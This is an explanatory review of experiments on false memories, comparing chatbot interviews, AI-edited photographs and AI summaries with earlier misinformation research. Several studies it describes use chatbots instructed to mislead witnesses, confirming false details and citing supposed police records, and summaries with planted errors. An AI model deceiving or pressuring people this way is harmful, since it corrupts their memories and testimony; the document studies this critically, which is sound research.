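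The photograph study's control group made more errors than the interview study's, even though it saw the originals twice. The tests probably explain part of the difference. All five critical items in the interview study asked about things that were not in the video, so someone who had forgotten what the robbers looked like would probably answer no to the question about a tattoo and be right. Some questions in the photograph study asked about things that were in the original, such as military uniforms, so forgetting could easily lead to a wrong answer. Participants in that study also had only about five seconds for each of 24 unrelated pictures.

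Chance could also account for some of the contrast. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the chatbot's true effect was probably an increase in errors of 17 to 34 percentage points, and the clips' an increase of 13 to 26, so the ranges overlap considerably. A rough comparison of the two experiments gives a P value of about 0.29 for added errors, 0.11 for the odds ratios and 0.07 for the ratios. Even if the experiments had otherwise been alike, they would not have shown clearly that the chatbot misled people more than the clips did.

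### Where does the article study fit?

The article study's ratio of 2.92, which comes from the blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, falls between the other two. Its place in a ranking by added errors depends on the control group's error rate. With a ratio of 2.92, a control rate below about 10% would mean that the misleading chatbot added fewer errors than the clips. A control rate above about 13% would mean that it added more than the generative chatbot in the interview study. (The control rate can't have been higher than 34%, because the misled group's rate would then exceed 100%.)

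Both possibilities are realistic, since the control groups in the other experiments had rates of 10.8% and 18.9%. The article study is also the least precise of the three. Each group had 36 people answering five critical items, which gives 180 answers per group, compared with 250 in the interview study and about 600 in the photograph study.

### Why can't these figures rank chatbots against pictures?

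The comparison depends heavily on which details the researchers chose. Among people who saw clips of edited photographs, 45.3% of answers about edited people were false, compared with 33.3% for edited surroundings. The clips would have had a much higher error rate than the chatbot if Pataranutaporn and colleagues had edited only people, and a lower one if they had edited only surroundings. The interview study's choice of a tattoo, a backpack and a brown hoodie was just as arbitrary. Chan and colleagues have put their raw data online, so anyone could work out which of the five details produced the most errors.

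The two studies also handled hesitant answers differently. On the interview study's scale, a 5 was only slightly on the "yes" side but counted as a false memory. In the photograph study, a participant leaning that way could choose "unsure" instead, and 15% to 18% of answers were "unsure". Excluding those answers raises the photograph study's error rates to 22.2% for the control group and 46.9% for the clips. The clips then added 24.7 percentage points, almost as many as the chatbot's 25.6. The same calculation for the interview study would exclude answers at the midpoint of the scale, but Chan and colleagues do not report how many there were.

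Pressure from the interviewer is perhaps the most important difference. In the chatbot studies, people had to answer a supposed police chatbot, which praised some answers and disputed others. An edited photograph can show a false detail vividly, but the viewer does not have to commit to an answer and is not challenged for disagreeing. The photograph study's participants also thought they were judging a filter, so they had no reason to rely on the second set as a guide to what the first had shown.

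The groups that got no feedback on their answers make a slightly better comparison, though the events and details still differ.

| False information without feedback | Error rate | Added errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading survey | 21.6% | 10.8 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 16.0 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 12.5 |

The edited photographs added more errors than one set of misleading questions and fewer than the other. This comparison gives no reason to think that a picture is inherently much stronger or weaker than a sentence at causing false memories.

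Earlier research on invented childhood events doesn't settle the question either. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Scoboria and colleagues that pooled eight such experiments, in which 30.4% of 423 participants formed a false memory. The rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included personal information and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event. This higher rate reflects all three conditions together, so it doesn't show what effect a photograph has, though it might mean that photographs interfere with imagining. In another experiment, cited in the photograph preprint, half of the participants developed a complete or partial false memory after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing imagery exercises over three interviews.

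Rankings across experiments can be unreliable, as the results for misleading text show. In the research that Neuroscience News covered, misleading AI summaries lowered people's accuracy about a video by 39 percentage points. The clips of edited photographs lowered the share of correct answers by 22 points. These figures would rank summaries as more misleading than pictures, but in the article study, a misleading summary had no statistically significant effect on false memories. The material also differed between experiments: one summary was of a video and another of an article, and some people were tested on a robbery and others on a set of photographs.

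### Do the three experiments agree about confidence?

MIT Media Lab describes the results of the three studies as "a consistent pattern". In all three, false information from a chatbot or an altered picture increased false memories. The results for confidence are less consistent.

In both the interview and photograph studies, the group with the most false memories was also the most confident in them. Average confidence rose from 0.48 to 1.02 on a 0-to-3 scale in the interview study, and from 4.54 to 5.41 on a 1-to-7 scale in the photograph study. The ratios, about 2.1 and 1.19, are hard to compare because the scales start at different points and a score of 4.54 can't double on a scale that stops at 7. As a share of each scale's range, the increases were 18% and 15%.

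The two scores also measure slightly different things. In the interview study, the same answer showed both whether a person had a false memory and how confident they were in it, while participants in the photograph study rated their confidence separately. Since both averages may include zeros for people without any false memories, the similar increases may partly reflect how many people were misled.

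In the article study, by contrast, the misleading chatbot did not make people more confident overall. According to Hedrih, people who talked to it were less confident in what they recalled than any of the other groups that used AI. This measure combines true and false memories, so they may still have been fairly sure of their false ones.

Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between groups in the interview study (P = 0.13) or the photograph study (P = 0.17). In the article study, the misleading chatbot group was less confident in its true memories than the honest groups were, perhaps because the honest groups had just reviewed the real points. A review does not always produce such a gap, however. The photograph study's control group had also just seen the originals again, and it was not significantly more confident in its correct answers than the people who saw altered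 versions.

The kind of feedback may partly explain this. The generative chatbot in the interview study was supposed to confirm people's correct answers to the harmless questions, whereas the misleading chatbot in the article study may have made people doubt what they had read.

### Did the false information damage other memories?

In the photograph study, people who saw edited pictures remembered the 12 untouched photographs about as well as everybody else. In the article study, people who talked to the misleading chatbot recognized fewer of the ten real points than any other group. The points in an article are connected, so confusion about one may spread to others more easily than it would between largely unrelated photographs, such as those of a bride and a military scene.

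The interview study could have helped test this explanation, because its memory test included 20 questions about other details of the robbery. But Chan and colleagues report how confident people were in their true memories, not how many true memories each group had.

### Persistence

Only the interview study retested people after a delay, and retesting the photograph groups could change the comparison considerably. In the interview study, the control group's error rate rose by 9.6 percentage points in a week, while the generative chatbot group's rose by 0.4. If the photograph groups had changed by the same amounts, the clips' ratio would have fallen from 2.05 to about 1.4. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same changes, especially since the photograph study's control group made more errors initially.

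### Who was more susceptible?

The interview and photograph studies used statistical models to look for people more prone to false memories. Neither gender nor the mental effort of the task was significant in either study. The table compares four other characteristics, some of which the two studies measured differently.

| Characteristic | Interview study | Photograph study |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | More false memories with general AI experience (P = 0.001), fewer with chatbot experience (P = 0.0003) | No significant relationship with experience of AI filters (P = 0.65) |
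| Age | Slightly fewer false memories among older people, not significant (P = 0.29) | Fewer among older people (P = 0.01) |
| Education | Slightly more with more education, not significant (P = 0.30) | Slightly more with more education, not significant (P = 0.39) |
| Trust | No significant relationship with trust in the AI system (P = 0.40) | No significant relationship with distrust of official information (P = 0.17) |

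The researchers asked about different kinds of experience with AI, which may explain why the results for familiarity seem to conflict. A person who often uses a filter to improve selfies may never have discussed anything with a chatbot. The interview study's results also point in opposite directions, so it would be hard to use them to predict the effect of experience with filters.

The results on age conflict less than they appear to. Younger people tended to have more false memories in both experiments, but the interview study's result could easily be due to chance. Combining the two P values gives about 0.01, the same as for the photograph study alone, so the interview study barely changes the evidence for an effect of age.

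The education results, by contrast, are weak but agree across studies. People with more education had slightly more false memories in the interview and photograph studies, and *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* reports a slight effect in the same direction for the article study. Combining the P values from the interview and photograph studies gives about 0.18, so chance could easily explain the pattern. A larger study might find an effect, but these results don't show that education makes people easier to mislead.

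### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair test would use one event and one set of false details, and vary only how people receive them. The robbery video would work, because an interviewer can describe its details in words and a picture can show them. Suppose the false detail is a brown hoodie. A chatbot could ask a question about the robber in the brown hoodie, a written report could mention it, and an edited frame from the video could show a green hoodie recolored brown. (Whether the chatbot or the picture editor needs to use AI is a separate question, which would require human interviewers and edits made by hand.)

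The researchers could prepare 12 such details and falsify a random six for each participant. The other six would measure how often the same person makes errors without being misled. Each detail would be false for about half of the participants, so an unusually easy or difficult one could no longer favor the chatbot or the picture. Differences between control groups would also matter much less.

Every participant would need to believe that the material came from the same source, such as a police file. The first chatbot group should get no feedback, since a photograph can't give any. A second group could then get feedback from the chatbot, to show how much that pressure adds. Honest versions of the conversation, the report and the picture would show how much people benefit from just going over the event again.

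Everyone would have to take the same memory test, with an "unsure" option and a separate confidence rating. Some questions should ask about things that were in the video and others about things that were not, so that neither forgetting nor a habit of saying yes always counts as a false memory. Half of the participants could take the test immediately and the other half only after a week. This would show whether the false memories last, without a first test affecting a second, as may have happened in the interview study.

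Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. The chatbot and the clips of edited photographs differed by about six percentage points in the errors they added. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the researchers would need roughly 160 people per group, assuming scores varied as much as they did among people who saw the clips. The Media Lab's groups had about 50 people in the interview and photograph studies and 36 in the article study.

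The researchers would also have to decide what counts as an equal amount of false information. They could show everyone each false detail once, briefly, which would test whether a picture is more misleading than a sentence. Or they could let people talk to the chatbot and browse the pictures as they normally would. A chatbot may repeat a false detail several times in a conversation, while someone browsing photographs may look at an edited one for a second. Pictures could therefore mislead people more when exposure is equal, even if chatbots mislead them more in ordinary use.

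## Was it the AI or the false content that misled people?

The false content was probably the main thing that misled people in the Media Lab experiments, but the researchers did not run the comparisons that would settle the question. Chan and colleagues did not test a human interviewer who gave the same feedback as the chatbot, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not test photographs that a person had edited by hand. Psychologists had already misled people with spoken feedback and ordinary photo-editing software, and their results give some idea of what those comparisons might have shown.

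### False content without AI, and AI without false content

Comparing some of the groups in the three experiments partly separates the effect of AI from the effect of false content. In the interview study, neither the misleading survey nor the pre-scripted chatbot used a language model, but right after the session, participants in both groups gave significantly more false answers than the control group. The rate of false answers was 25.6 percentage points above the control group's with the generative chatbot and 16 points above it with the pre-scripted one, which leaves 9.6 points for GPT-4's feedback.

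The other two experiments also tested AI output that was not designed to mislead. In the article study, people who talked to the honest chatbot had fewer false memories than people who talked to the misleading one, although GPT-4o wrote both chatbots' messages. In the photograph study, AI-generated clips of unedited photographs did not lead to significantly more false answers than the photographs themselves.

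However, the false content can't be the whole explanation. In the article study, the false claims had a clear effect in a conversation but no significant effect in a summary, so how people receive a falsehood seems to matter too. This comparison doesn't show whether the conversation has to be with an AI system.

### Who could have given the feedback?

A fair test of the chatbot would add a group in which a person asks the same 25 questions and responds to the answers in the same way. Either the person or the chatbot could mislead witnesses more. Witnesses may find it harder to contradict a police officer across a table than a chatbot, but they may also put more trust in a computer that seems to have the case records.

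Chan and colleagues cite one experiment that compared a machine with people. A social robot gave participants incorrect words before a memory test, and its influence was comparable to that of humans. Participants incorporated 77% of the false words into their memories. This suggests a machine can be about as misleading as a person, but misremembering a few words is very different from misremembering a robbery, and the robot did not converse the way GPT-4 can.

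The feedback may not have required a language model. All 25 questions called for a yes or a no, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm some answers and dispute others. They could have written three replies to each question (for "yes", "no" and "not sure") and put all 75 into the pre-scripted chatbot. If those fixed replies had misled people as often as GPT-4's did, the language model would have done little more than save the researchers from writing them. If they had misled fewer people, that would be good evidence that responding to a witness's own words makes feedback more misleading.

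Every questioned group in the interview study was asked the five misleading questions. Testing a chatbot that asked only open, neutral questions, such as "What happened after the robbers came in?", would show whether an AI interviewer carries any risk when its questions contain no falsehoods. Such a chatbot might even protect a witness who would otherwise have been asked leading questions by an officer.

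Human interviewers can produce false memories through feedback. The American psychologist Maria Zaragoza and colleagues reported in 2001 that confirming feedback increased false memories. Rich and colleagues later tested whether such feedback also affects what people say when they describe an event in their own words. Their interviewers made participants invent answers about things they had never witnessed, then responded either neutrally or with a confirmation such as "that's right!" A week later, participants who had received confirmation included more of the invented events in their accounts.

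In a second experiment, the researchers warned participants that the interview had been misleading, then asked for their accounts. Confirmation still increased false recall, though the overall level was somewhat lower than in the first experiment.

This result is more striking than the chatbot's because the participants had made up the false information themselves, knew it at the time, and still volunteered it a week later. Participants in the interview study only had to agree that they had seen a car. The two designs are too different to show whether a human interviewer's feedback is stronger than GPT-4's, but they give little reason to think the effect depends on AI.

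### A balloon ride made in Photoshop

The lack of hand-edited pictures is a smaller problem for the photograph study, because viewers see only the finished picture. If a retoucher and an AI tool added the same smile to a photograph of the same bride, the two pictures should mislead people equally. A group shown hand-edited photographs would therefore mostly test the quality of the editing.

Psychologists were using edited photographs to create false memories more than twenty years before the Media Lab did. In 2002, Kimberley Wade and colleagues got childhood photographs of 20 students from their relatives. They used Photoshop to paste each student, as a child, into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride that the relatives confirmed had never happened. Over one to two weeks, they interviewed each student three times about this picture and three real photographs. When students couldn't remember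 an event, the interviewer asked them to close their eyes and imagine being there.

Nobody remembered the balloon ride when they first saw the picture. By the end of the first interview, seven students remembered it at least partially, and by the end of the third, ten did, four clearly and six partially. One of them initially had "no memory whatsoever" of being in a balloon but later recalled that the ride had cost about $10 and that their mother had probably taken the photograph from the ground.

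The picture did not show the price of the ride. On average, less than 30% of what the students said about the event matched details in the photograph. The picture gave them a reason to believe the ride had happened, but they supplied much of the memory themselves, with a lot of encouragement from the interviewer. The Media Lab's participants looked at the altered pictures once and then took a test, without that encouragement, so their errors are better evidence of what a picture can do on its own.

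In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words* (2005), Maryanne Garry and Wade then compared fake photographs of the balloon ride with written stories about it. The stories produced more false memories.

Edited news photographs can also change what people report about public events. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italian participants either original or doctored photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 protest in Rome against the Iraq war. People who saw the doctored Tiananmen picture estimated that more people had taken part. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture recalled more physical confrontation, property damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join a future protest. The experiment had 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), and the pictures affected younger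 and older adults alike.

This is very close to a danger that Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe in their paper on the photograph study, where they suggest that AI edits could gradually change how people remember the size or mood of a protest. Loftus had helped to show the same thing 17 years earlier without generative AI. (The Beijing result is perhaps less impressive than it sounds. Few Italians can have had a firm memory of the size of the crowd, and a photograph is a sensible thing to base an estimate on.)

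### Does a more realistic fake mislead more people?

AI lets people without any skill produce convincing pictures and video. If a convincing fake misleads many more people than a crude one, AI tools could be more dangerous than the software Wade and colleagues used, even if each edit has the same content.

Some evidence suggests that realism matters less than you might expect. *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* (2017) describes a study in which psychologists added protesters and unrest to pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London and the 2011 royal wedding. Some participants saw a version with a written disclaimer or deliberately bad editing. The researchers concluded that pictures can influence beliefs about past events even when they are obviously not credible, perhaps because they make the false version familiar or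 easy to imagine. However, the study measured beliefs about famous events, and a clumsy edit might work less well on a photograph that someone had looked at two minutes earlier.

In 2023, Gillian Murphy, who led the Irish repeat of the mall experiment, made a more direct comparison with her colleagues. They told 436 people about film remakes that do not exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith, using either a deepfake clip or a short written description. The average rate of false memory was 49%, and the clips were no more effective than the text.

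That experiment comes closer than any of the Media Lab's to keeping the false content the same while changing the technology, and the technology made no detectable difference. But people hear about remakes they never watch, so the claim was easy to believe without a clip. Video might add more when a claim is harder to believe, or when people have to recall what something looked like.

### Cheap, interactive and common

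Pataranutaporn and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers in the earlier experiments had to edit the pictures by hand, plan the interviews carefully and win participants' trust, which limited how many people they could mislead. AI could automate both making the false pictures and presenting them.

This argument requires only that AI-made falsehoods mislead people and reach more of them, even if AI is no more misleading than a person. The experiments show that these falsehoods can mislead, but a memory experiment can't show how far they spread. In the photograph study, edited photographs raised the rate of false answers by 12.5 percentage points, or about one extra false answer for every eight questions about an edited picture. That effect hardly matters if a psychologist shows the pictures to 20 students, but it could matter a great deal if phones make similar changes to millions of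 family albums.

An edit can distort someone's memory of a day only if it changes something worth remembering and the person later relies on the picture. Many automatic edits probably meet neither condition, so counting altered pictures would greatly overstate the number of false memories. The researchers did not measure or estimate how often edits meet both conditions.

The argument from interactivity has more experimental support. Immediately after the session, the generative chatbot had misled people more often than the pre-scripted one had. The misleading chatbot in the article study could also fit a false claim to whatever a person had just said. A printed survey can't do that, and a human pollster has to be paid and can do it with only one person at a time.

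Flam describes the findings as evidence that AI could amplify people's ability to implant false memories. That fits the experiments better than MIT Media Lab's phrase "unprecedented capacity", because Flam presents AI as a tool that extends a human technique. But the description also implies that someone wants to mislead others, as the researchers did when they wrote instructions for their chatbots.

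### Errors that nobody asked for

AI systems also make mistakes when their users want accurate answers. These errors can reach people whom no one is trying to deceive and who have no reason to be suspicious, such as an employee reading an automatic summary of a meeting. They also change the answer to whether AI or false content is to blame, because in these cases the false content would not exist without the AI system.

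In September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Kohno, researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington, studied this problem in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They first examined how accurately AI systems summarize a video, then tested how a false summary affects people who have watched it.

The researchers used two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches an intersection, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only meaningful difference is that one intersection has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. The researchers gave each clip to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times, which produced 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they told the models to write at least 300 words, stay neutral, and not speculate or make anything up.

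Every summary contained between seven and 21 mistakes.

| Problem | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 95% |
| Got a less important detail wrong | 90% |
| Got a central detail wrong | 65% |
| Added something that was not in the video | 60% |

The researchers had listed 19 central details in advance, and the average summary left out 51.6% of them. Some summaries added pedestrians or vehicles. In one, the pedestrian shifted position slightly without entering the road.

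These are very poor results for such a simple video, but 20 summaries of two nearly identical clips can't establish a general error rate. Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model from 2025, and a stronger one might well detect the collision. Both systems had explicit instructions in the prompt not to invent anything, so the errors did not come from an instruction to mislead.

### A stop sign becomes a yield sign

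For the memory experiment, the researchers recruited American adults through Prolific. News reports give the sample size as 328 or 331. According to Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), a Russian report on the paper, 360 people started, 331 finished both sessions, and the main analysis included the 328 who passed the attention checks.

Participants watched one of the two clips. They returned 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and took a test of 12 two-choice questions. One question asked whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of the people whose summary named the correct sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one.

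The misleading summary did not damage memory of the video in general. Participants answered the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time. For example, 96.6% knew the accident happened in daytime, a detail the summaries did not mention.

The 39-percentage-point difference is large, but some of it probably comes from the accurate summary helping people remember the sign. Everyone read about one sign or the other between the video and the test, so we don't know how many people would have remembered the sign without a summary. If 70% would have, the false version lowered accuracy by about 25 points and the accurate version raised it by about 14. The photograph study has the same problem, since its control group saw the original photographs twice.

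The timing also favored a large effect. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed slides of a car accident to a total of 1,242 people and swapped stop and yield signs. They found that misleading information misled people more when it came just before the test than right after the event. Sim, Eiger and Kohno presented their misleading information a day or two after the video and just before the test. In the Media Lab experiments, the gap was only a few minutes.

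In one of the 1978 experiments, people chose the correct sign 75% of the time after a psychologist's question gave them consistent information, and 41% of the time after the question gave them misleading information. That 34-point gap is close to the 39-point gap for the ChatGPT summaries, though the delays and materials differed, so the similarity may be partly luck.

The researchers also planted the error about the sign in the 2026 experiment. They started with one of the better ChatGPT summaries and replaced its description of the sign with AI-written text from other summaries, so that the accurate and misleading versions would otherwise match. This was a sensible way to isolate one detail, but it means they measured how often AI systems make errors and how much a planted error misleads people, not how much the systems' own errors mislead people.

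SmarterArticles goes too far in arguing that this caveat matters less than it seems because the first part of the research showed that errors "of exactly this kind" are routine. The most common problem was omission, which is quite different from naming the wrong road sign. Somebody who watched a car hit a pedestrian will probably notice if the summary leaves it out, and may then distrust the rest. A wrong sign in an otherwise accurate summary is much easier to miss. The worst summaries may therefore be less dangerous to memory than fairly good ones with a single plausible mistake.

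### Did it matter who people thought had written the summary?

The researchers told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those with the AI label remembered the correct sign, compared with 43.4% of those with the human label. The difference was not statistically significant.

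The photograph study had no such comparison, because every group saw the same label. In the summary experiment, people read the same misleading text under different labels. They didn't trust it much more when it was labelled as written by AI rather than by a person, and they didn't discount it either. The labels in the Media Lab's 2022 experiment on deceptive explanations made just as little difference.

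Neuroscience News writes that knowing about the AI author "offered zero cognitive defense", but the data are not precise enough to show that. Judging by the percentages, only about 80 people were in each label group, so the AI label could plausibly have lowered accuracy by up to 12 percentage points or raised it by up to 18. The experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement, which would be useful. Its results do make it unlikely that a label could undo most of the damage from the false content.

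The researchers also found no significant link between the effect and people's trust in AI or how often they used chatbots. Trust in the AI system did not significantly predict false memories in the interview study either. If AI's authority were an important part of the explanation, people who trusted it more should have been easier to mislead.

### Checking an AI-written police report

Police officers in several American states already file reports drafted by software from body-camera audio. Officers are supposed to correct any mistakes, but Sim, Eiger and Kohno point out that the mistakes could instead change the officers' memories. An officer who reads a wrong detail in a draft may check it against a memory that the draft has already influenced.

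In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested two possible safeguards. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

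The two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage, were both largely effective. Looking for errors gives people a reason to compare the report with what they remember, and footage gives them a more reliable record than memory to compare it with. Neither safeguard has much to do with AI, so both would presumably help just as much with errors in a report that an officer wrote without it.

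## Do the wrong answers show that memories changed?

The wrong answers show that false information changed what people reported, and many people probably believed their answers. But none of the three experiments can show that their original memories changed. A witness who reports a tattoo that no robber had may have a changed memory of the robber. Or the witness may never have noticed whether the robber had a tattoo and accepted what the chatbot wrote, or may remember that there was no tattoo and be deferring to the police.

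### Altered memory, acceptance and compliance

Psychologists have argued about these possibilities since the 1980s. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) illustrate them with a witness called Mike, who saw a hammer, later heard about a screwdriver, and then reported a screwdriver. The suggestion may have erased or weakened Mike's memory of the hammer. If he never noticed the hammer, he may have accepted the only tool anyone mentioned to him. Or he may remember both tools and report the screwdriver because he trusts the other source more than himself, which is a kind of compliance.

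Mike could also remember both tools and wrongly believe that he saw the screwdriver. That would be a failure of source monitoring (judging where a detail came from), and he would have a false memory while his memory of the hammer stayed intact. Testing whether he still remembers the hammer therefore can't show whether he sincerely remembers a screwdriver.

### A hammer, a screwdriver and a wrench

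In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the usual memory test exaggerates how much misleading information damages memory. People taking the test must choose between the true detail and the false one. If the true detail was a hammer and the false one a screwdriver, people who never noticed the hammer but heard about the screwdriver will tend to choose the screwdriver. The misled group then scores lower even if nobody in it has forgotten anything. McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test replaces the false detail with something new, so people choose between the hammer and, for example, a wrench.

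Suppose that in each group of 100 people, 40 remember the hammer and 60 never noticed it. In the control group, half of those 60 guess correctly, so 70 people choose the hammer on either test. In the misled group, suppose 30 of the 60 remember hearing about a screwdriver. On the usual test, those 30 choose the screwdriver and the other 30 guess, so 55 people answer correctly (40 + 15). On the modified test, all 60 have to guess, so the total is 70 again.

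Now suppose the suggestion also erased the hammer from ten people's memories, so they remember only the screwdriver. The table shows the number of correct answers in each case.

| Group of 100 | Hammer or screwdriver? | Hammer or wrench? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 70 | 70 |
| Misled, no memories erased | 55 | 70 |
| Misled, ten memories erased | 45 | 65 |

McCloskey and Zaragoza found no misinformation effect with their test and concluded that misleading suggestions leave the original memory unharmed. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The Fate of Memory* that this was plausible but that the test might not be sensitive enough. In the example, erasing a quarter of the hammer memories reduces the number of correct answers by only five, because half of the people who lost the memory guess "hammer" anyway. With one question per person, researchers would need almost 1,400 people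 per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, used yes-or-no questions instead of a forced choice. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, pooled the experiments that had used the modified test and found that a misinformation effect can appear even on that test. The effect was more likely in experiments where people recognized more of the original details, which makes sense because a suggestion can't damage a memory that never formed.

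So misinformation sometimes makes the original harder to remember, but this effect is small, and the original memory may not be erased. In experiments from the 1980s, Debra Bekerian and John Bowers eliminated the misinformation effect by recreating the original conditions at the test, which could not have worked if the memories had been erased.

Some psychologists still consider erasure possible, though. In 2013, Jason Chan (who was not involved in the interview study) and Jessica LaPaglia found that misinformation impaired memories that people had recalled just beforehand, but not others. Other psychologists dispute their interpretation. If it is right, it could apply to the generative chatbot, which repeated false details just after people had thought back to the video.

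*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* is the largest review, a meta-analysis of 432 studies with 51,845 participants. It suggests that the misinformation effect comes from a mixture of memory processes and the strategies people use to answer different kinds of test.

### Did witnesses defer to the police chatbot?

The generative chatbot gave people good reasons to accept what it said. It cited police records in the exchange about the tattoo, and Chan and colleagues had also prompted it to cite other witnesses. Someone who believes that police records and other witnesses mention a tattoo could sensibly report one without remembering it.

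In the other groups, the misleading survey increased false answers without any police chatbot, and the pre-scripted police chatbot did not add significantly to that increase. Deference is therefore most plausible as an explanation for the extra false answers that came with GPT-4's feedback.

The test asked, "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?" A witness who trusted the records but did not remember seeing a tattoo should have answered no. But people may not distinguish carefully between having seen a tattoo and knowing that there was one, especially if they think they are helping to describe a robber.

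A participant could answer "Definitely Yes" because they had a vivid image of a tattoo or because they completely trusted the police, so the confidence scores can't distinguish between the two.

The one-week test is more informative. Participants took it as a separate online survey that asked them to recall the video, with no chatbot to contradict them. If they had only been giving in to pressure, the rate of false answers should have fallen, but it stayed at about 37%. But people who believed the chatbot had records could still have believed this a week later, and some may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent. A better check would have been to tell half of the participants, before the second test, that the chatbot had no records. Any false answers this group still gave would be much harder to attribute to deference.

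The modified test would have been of little use here because it works when a suggestion contradicts a detail in the original, for example by naming a screwdriver instead of a hammer. The tattoo was an addition, and the video contained no other tattoo for people to forget. The false claims in the article study, such as the one about surveillance grants, were also additions. The best evidence in that study that original memories were damaged is that people recognized fewer real points, though doubt could also explain this.

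### Did people ever notice the bride's expression?

In the photograph study, the main alternative to a changed memory is that participants accepted edited details because they had no memory of the originals. With about five seconds per picture, they probably missed many of the details that the researchers later asked about. A person who never noticed a bride's expression, and then saw her smiling in the edited version, can remember only the smile.

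Participants who reported that smile could also have reasonably inferred it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had introduced the second set as filtered versions of the first, and people don't expect a filter to change an expression. Psychologists call this a consistency assumption. Unless people have reason to think that two accounts differ, they search their memory for one relevant detail and report it.

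The question about the bride included the words "the original picture", which made clear which version was meant. But the paper's other sample question, about a military presence, used only "the picture". If the test used both wordings, some people may have accurately described a version other than the original.

The "unsure" option let people avoid guessing, and the share who chose it did not differ significantly between the groups, so the edits did more than make people doubtful. But the option only helps with people who realize they don't know the answer. Someone who assumes that both versions showed the same smile has no reason to choose it. That person might also give a high confidence rating, because they remember the smile clearly and are wrong only about which version it came from.

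A modified test could have offered the original detail and a new one. For example, if a picture taken at noon had been changed to show a sunset, participants could have chosen between noon and night. To find out whether people sincerely believed the sunset was in the original, the researchers could have asked whether they had seen it in the first set, the second set, both or neither. In the interview study, the choices could have been the video, the chatbot's messages, both or neither. Asking people to describe the tattoo might also have helped, since someone who had only deferred to the records would have had little to describe.

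Asking people where they remember a detail from can change the results considerably. In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found no misinformation effect when they asked for the source of each detail instead of using a forced choice. In other experiments that asked about sources, people still often said they had seen suggested details in the original event. If participants in the Media Lab experiments made that error, it would be much stronger evidence of false memories than their yes-or-no answers are.

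### What warnings can recover

If misinformation erases the original memory, warning people afterward should not bring it back. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 studies of such warnings, given just before the memory test. The table gives the average results from the studies that directly compared people with and without a warning.

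| | No warning | Warning before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the original detail, misled | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct about the original detail, control | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Endorsed the false detail, misled | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| Endorsed the false detail, control | 17.7% | 19.5% |

On both measures, the gap between misled and control answers shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 9. Loftus and colleagues, in their 2025 review, describe the reduction as "nearly half", which is too low. So in these studies, much of the misinformation effect did not come from permanent damage to memory.

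Elimination could explain part of the recovery. A person who has to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, and learns not to trust the screwdriver, will choose the hammer even without remembering it. But about 40% of the results on original details came from tests in which people had to recall the answer themselves, where elimination helps much less. The errors that remained after a warning don't prove that the original memories were erased either, because people may still have confused the sources.

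Brain scans fit the idea that warnings make people search harder for their memory of the original event. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment by Jessica Karanian's team in which people saw an event and later heard misinformation about it. Warnings increased activity in visual regions of the brain and reduced it in auditory ones. Warnings given before and after the misinformation worked about equally well, although earlier research had found late warnings much less effective. According to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020), Karanian thinks police could protect testimony by adopting such warnings.

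### A general warning and a specific one

In Blank and Launay's analysis, more specific warnings did not work significantly better than less specific ones, but only two of the papers used a warning that named the false detail. One of those warnings told people that a woman in the slides did not have cereal with her breakfast, and it almost eliminated the effect. The effect was no longer significant when warnings explained why the researchers had planted false details, but only three studies had tried this, and the advantage over other warnings was borderline under stricter assumptions.

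In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, Higham, Blank and Luna (2017) compared general and specific warnings. They showed 48 students slides of a staged murder, each followed by a description with one false detail. Before the test, they told everyone that the descriptions contained errors. For half of the students, they also printed the questions about falsified details in red and the other questions in green.

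With only the general warning, students still did worse on questions about falsified details. They were also more confident in their wrong answers to those questions than in their other wrong answers (65% versus 54%). With the colors, both differences disappeared. A second experiment, in which people had to recall the answers, again found that the specific warning worked better.

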